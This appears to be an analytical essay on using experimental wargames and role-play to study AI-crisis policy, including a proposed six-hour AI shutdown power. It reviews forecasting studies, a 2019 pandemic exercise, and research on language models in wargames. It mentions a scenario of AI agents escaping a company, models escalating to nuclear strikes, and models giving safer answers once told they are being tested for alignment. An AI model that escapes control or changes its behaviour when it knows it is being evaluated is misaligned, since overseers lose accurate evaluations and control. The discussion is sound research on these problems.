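The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* recommends experimental wargames for studying how AI might affect decisions about nuclear weapons. The same approach would work for a proposed law, such as one creating a power to order any company to switch off a named AI system within six hours. Organisers could recruit 24 groups of 12 people, pair groups with similar numbers of serving officials, and toss a coin to decide which group in each pair has the power. The project would be large but feasible, since RAND ran its economic scenarios 26 times.

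All 24 groups would start with the same cyberattack-like disruption and the same uncertain intelligence, but the disruption would have one of three real causes, with eight groups facing each. The groups without the power would read a page of equal length about existing law, so that both halves had thought about legal powers before play began. The groups without the power could still ask companies to switch systems off voluntarily.

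| Real cause | Groups with the power | Groups without | What a shutdown would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents escaped from an American company | 4 | 4 | Help, if it comes before they spread |
| Chinese state hackers attacked | 4 | 4 | Take useful tools from defenders |
| A faulty software update spread | 4 | 4 | Add to the disruption |

The faulty update matters because RAND's AI scenarios always contain a real AI crisis, so players who choose emergency measures never see the consequences of a false alarm. The week of outages in November 2026 was alarming but had ordinary causes.

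Before the first session, outside engineers would have to write down what happens after each possible decision, including whether a company refuses a voluntary request. Otherwise a facilitator who liked the new power could make it succeed. Players would record their recommendations privately before the discussion and again at the end, which would show whether the discussion had changed their minds. The main measure, also fixed in advance, would be whether the group's final decision on a shutdown suited the real cause.

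The organisers should count each group as one result, because 12 people who have argued for two hours do not give 12 independent answers. Suppose 10 of the 12 groups with the power made a suitable decision, compared with six of the 12 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. If only four groups without the power made a suitable decision, chance would produce a gap at least as large about one time in 28. Twenty-four groups could therefore reveal a large benefit or a serious danger, but they would probably miss a modest improvement.

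Comparing the results across the three causes would be at least as useful as the total. If groups with the power used it regardless of the cause, legislators would have a strong reason to require a quick technical check before any order took effect. If groups without the power did just as well by asking companies to cooperate, the case for a new law would be weaker, provided the engineers had been realistic about how often a company would agree.

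## What research on other wargames says about their reliability

Researchers in other fields have run controlled comparisons of this kind, and some have checked games against real events. Their results are encouraging about how well games predict disputes between people and expose weak spots in government, but much less so about whether anyone fixes those weak spots afterwards.

### Role-play as a forecast

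When New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of the competing firms. The players behaved so differently from what the executives expected that the company ignored the exercise. Ignoring it hurt the company, and one of its managers later said that the exercise had "already foretold the future".

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tested role-playing as a way to predict decisions in six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. Role-players, most of them university students, each read about one character, took on that role and then read about the dispute. They met in groups and argued until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually in an hour or less. Other people and 21 game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically, read the same kind of material and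 predicted the outcome without role-playing. For each conflict, everyone chose from the same list of three to six possible decisions.

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seeking government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Proposed deal between two companies | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
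| Investment in new steel plants | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Drug company and its customers | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average correct | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

Role-playing was right more than twice as often as unaided judgment, which did no better than guessing. In five of the six conflicts, most role-play groups reached the real decision, so an organiser who ran the game several times and followed the majority would have done better than one who ran it once. Green's *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004), a follow-up on eight conflicts, found similar accuracy rates of 62 percent for role-playing and 32 percent for unaided judgment.

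This may be partly because a role changes what people notice. Green cites an older experiment in which people made different forecasts from the same numbers, depending on whether they were playing cost analysts or sales analysts. Something similar may explain why safety-minded players raced in Intelligence Rising.

The test was easier than real forecasting in some ways. Players picked from a short list that included the right answer, and nobody can guarantee that for a crisis that hasn't happened. The people who wrote the descriptions generally knew how the conflict had ended and may have included the facts that turned out to matter. These advantages probably raised everyone's scores, but they don't explain why role-players beat people who read the same facts.

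Much of the evidence also comes from one source. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, and his colleagues had collected 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts in earlier studies. Role-playing beat unaided judgment by an average of 42 percentage points on the four conflicts from those studies, and by 22 points on the two that Green added. A 22-point advantage is still useful, but six or even eight conflicts are a small sample of the disputes a government might want to predict.

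Another objection is that most of the unaided judges were students, whereas a government would ask experts. *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* (2020) reports that experts using no formal method got only 16 percent of 172 predictions right, compared with 56 percent for role-players. It adds that role-playing predicts best when two conflicting parties respond to large changes.

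RAND's simulated National Security Council includes only one of the parties. The closest match in Green's set is the drug company case, where all the players took the roles of board members and nobody represented the customers. Role-playing still did well there, but a company's board has a fairly obvious interest in profit. Officials facing an AI crisis would first have to agree on what their country's interests were.

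### Playing the same game with one thing changed

The proposed test of a shutdown power would be an experimental wargame, which randomly assigns some groups to play under the changed condition. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) recommends wargames for studying rare events, on which researchers have little other data.

Strategists have argued since the 1950s about whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely, because leaders may find them easier to use. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, tested this with an online game called SIGNAL. Three players run fictional countries for five rounds and score points by building infrastructure, collecting resources and holding territory. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons. In 209 games they had only large ones, and in another 216 they also had low-yield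 weapons and weapons that disable electronics.

Players used a nuclear weapon in about 73 percent of games both with and without the smaller weapons. The smaller weapons raised the estimated odds of nuclear use by 2 percent, but the results are compatible with anything from cutting the odds by a third to raising them by half. That much uncertainty remained after 425 games, so the handful of runs behind most AI exercises can reveal only very large effects.

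Reddie and Goldblum also studied the question with a survey, in which people read about a growing crisis and advised their leader. Having the smaller weapons made escalation more likely in the survey, but had no clear effect on players who faced armed opponents. RAND's players are closer to the survey respondents, since no opponent responds to them. A finding that officials would use some new power might therefore disappear if another team could respond.

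Games with more players who had worked in national security were not detectably more or less likely to involve the use of nuclear weapons. Individual players who said they knew about nuclear issues were somewhat less likely to use the weapons first, but the evidence for this is weak. The players came from a university laboratory, an online marketplace for small jobs and other convenient sources, so few can have been senior officials.

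Green's results support the same conclusion. Two of the groups playing the nurses' dispute, made up of people such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators, argued for an hour and a half without reaching an agreement, though both then correctly named the real outcome. Students playing the same dispute usually agreed on that outcome in under an hour.

Organisers can therefore probably use cheaper players to study how people choose in a given situation. They can't use them to find gaps in a government's preparations, because an online volunteer doesn't know whether the Treasury has a plan.

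### Crimson Contagion and the pandemic that followed

In 2020, the US government had an unusually good chance to compare an exercise with a real crisis. From 13 to 16 August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had run Crimson Contagion, which simulated a new bird flu spreading around the world. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council among the participants. The August event followed two tabletop exercises and a seminar. It was a functional exercise, in which staff make the calls, send the requests and write the briefings their jobs would require in a real emergency.

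Less than five months later, a real virus was spreading. Several of the exercise's main findings came true with little alteration.

| What HHS found in the exercise | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|
| HHS was meant to lead but could not direct other departments | The emergency management agency, FEMA, took over coordination in March |
| HHS would need more than $10 billion immediately | Congress approved the first $8.3 billion in early March |
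| The country could not make enough masks, and imports would fall short | Hospitals ran short, and staff reused masks |
| Officials were unclear how to use the Defense Production Act for medical supplies | The President ordered General Motors to make ventilators in late March |

The exercise also produced small, practical findings. HHS and FEMA tracked the crisis with different software, so they struggled to keep a shared picture of it. Both also sent briefings to the White House, and people were confused about which were official. That confusion came up because staff actually had to send the briefings, and a two-hour discussion around a table probably would not have revealed it.

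But HHS misjudged one legal obstacle in Crimson Contagion. It thought that FEMA's disaster fund would probably be unavailable, because the law governing the fund does not define a flu pandemic as a major disaster. In March 2020 President Trump declared an emergency under that same law, and the money became available. Players in AI exercises may make the same mistake when they conclude that the government lacks the power to do something. For example, few of them would have predicted that an export control letter could take two AI models offline in an afternoon.

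An exercise can also show that a system has little slack without showing which part will break. This exercise missed one of the most damaging failures. In February 2020, the first coronavirus test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) turned out to be faulty, which set the country back by weeks. HHS's key findings covered shortages of medical supplies, including tests, but not the possibility that the government's own test might not work.

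#### What had been fixed in between

The administration had done little about many of the exercise's lessons by the time the virus arrived, according to HuffPost's summary of a *New York Times* investigation. The HHS official in charge of the exercise signed a memo on its findings on 9 December 2019, asking colleagues to write the solutions into their policies and plans. The CDC learned of the outbreak three weeks later, on 30 December, according to HSGAC (2022), the Senate committee on homeland security.

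Three weeks was far too short to build mask factories or persuade Congress to create a $10 billion fund. The failure to fix problems that had persisted for years is harder to excuse. *Biodefense* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 74 exercises on biological incidents involving several agencies between 2009 and 2019. It also reviewed more than 500 findings from 19 after-action reports, 11 on exercises and eight on real outbreaks. It concluded that many of the problems were long-standing, and that the departments did not routinely work together to look for patterns and root causes across their exercises.

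So the government held plenty of exercises, but nobody was responsible for noticing that they kept finding the same things. Real emergencies were more effective than exercises at getting funding. After the 2014 Ebola outbreak, Congress approved $5.4 billion, some of which went to the HHS office that later ran Crimson Contagion, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*.

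Better follow-up would not have solved everything, because leaders who get a plan and a warning from an exercise may still not believe the warning when a crisis comes. HSGAC's majority also blamed the Trump administration for early actions that did not reflect how serious the crisis was.

Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to press for fixes. HHS restricted its after-action report to people who needed to know, and formally released it only in September 2020, in response to a public records request. Secrecy is a common problem in military wargaming too. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* quotes a 2023 GAO finding that there are "barriers to accessing wargame data". RAND's AI exercises are more open, because anyone can read the reports and ask an agency what it has done.

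### Language models in the players' seats

Language models could make experimental wargames much cheaper, provided they imitated officials well enough.

An early test of whether language models play wargames as people do had discouraging results. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play a crisis near Taiwan in 48 teams, each advising the US President as members of the National Security Council. Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulated teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine. By this measure, the more capable models were less like the experts.

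The simulated discussions were worse than the decisions. Players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when the researchers told the models to, and Lamparth and colleagues called the result "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what a team did. Such players would be almost useless in RAND's exercises, where the analysts learn a lot from officials' disagreements.

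Those models are now very old, and newer ones reason about their opponents in much more detail. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises against one another. The models bluffed, predicted each other's moves and reflected on their own weaknesses, but none ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won 75 percent of the games with one.

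Specialists disagree about why models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think one reason is that the models learned from a literature that says much more about threats and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the design of the games leads models to escalate. In their game, two nuclear-armed AI players kept finding ways out of a border crisis, but when the researchers gave one of them the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they don't claim to have settled the question.

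Small changes in wording can matter just as much. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war. Their average answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 21 to 7 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling them that they were being tested for alignment with human values. The chance of success mattered most to 17 of the 20 models before the sentence was added, while civilian deaths mattered most to 12 afterwards. A scenario about rogue AI may contain many similar hints of a test, so an organiser could mistake a model's reaction to the test for a view about the crisis.

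As with a biased script, running the game more times doesn't correct a model's bias, because every copy of the model has the same bias. Organisers need to compare the model with something outside it, preferably people playing the same game. Many studies lack that comparison. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), in which eight models bargain over Greenland, acknowledges that no people played its game.

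NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a partial substitute. NATO defence attachés played through an Arctic crisis against an AI playing Russia, then joined outside specialists in judging whether its behaviour looked Russian. But specialists can tell only whether the moves fit what they already believe about Russia, so they would also accept a convincing stereotype.

Simulated officials therefore can't replace real ones in the exercises that matter most here. Nobody has shown that a model's choices in an AI crisis match those of a cabinet. Even a model that perfectly imitated a Treasury official's manner would lack inside information, such as the contents of an unpublished plan or the fact that its author has left.

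Models can be much more useful in supporting roles. Panda and Reddie suggest having them check a scenario for gaps beforehand, prepare answers to players' likely questions and sort the notes afterwards. They could also play the public. Emergency planners interviewed for *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) complained that ordinary tabletop exercises treat people as "a kind of blank human". In RAND's rogue-AI runs, two groups tried to guess whether frightened residents would start smashing robots. Simulated residents could have given them possibilities to consider, though not a forecast.

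League and Dawson add that people will probably make future decisions with AI advisers. An exercise set in 2027 that gives its players no AI model to consult may already be unrealistic. A model added for this purpose would act as an AI adviser, so it would not need to resemble an official.

### What carries over to AI exercises

Green could score forecasts because the real conflicts were over, whereas exercises about a rogue AI have no real outcome to score against. The role-play results are most relevant to the parts of an AI crisis that are ordinary disputes between people, such as a company resisting a government order or two governments bargaining over a pause. They give no reason to trust an exercise on the parts that depend on what an AI system would do, because a student can work out what an underpaid nurse wants much more easily than a rogue AI's goals.

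Organisers could build a record now by playing out real disputes before they end. For example, several groups could act out the negotiations in Congress over the AI Kill Switch Act, or the first use of the new incident channel between Washington and Beijing. The organisers would seal the results until the outcome was known. Collecting 10 or 20 cases would take some years, but they would show whether role-playing predicts outcomes as well in AI policy as it did for nurses' pay.

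The evidence on finding weaknesses applies better to AI exercises, because many of the problems in Crimson Contagion had little to do with flu. The agency in charge lacked the power to direct others, funding was not ready, and officials didn't know how to use a law they already had. Players in AI exercises have run into very similar problems. But the pandemic planners had the advantage of earlier outbreaks to base their scenario on and written plans to test. If officials have no plan for AI, an exercise will mostly show them that they lack one, which is useful only the first time.

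Acting on the findings may be harder for AI than it was for pandemics. HHS ran Crimson Contagion itself, and its own official asked for the changes, whereas no department has to respond to a list of gaps published by RAND. To avoid repeating the experience of 2020, a government could make one official responsible for each gap, set a date for closing it, and then rerun the scenario to see whether players still get stuck in the same place.
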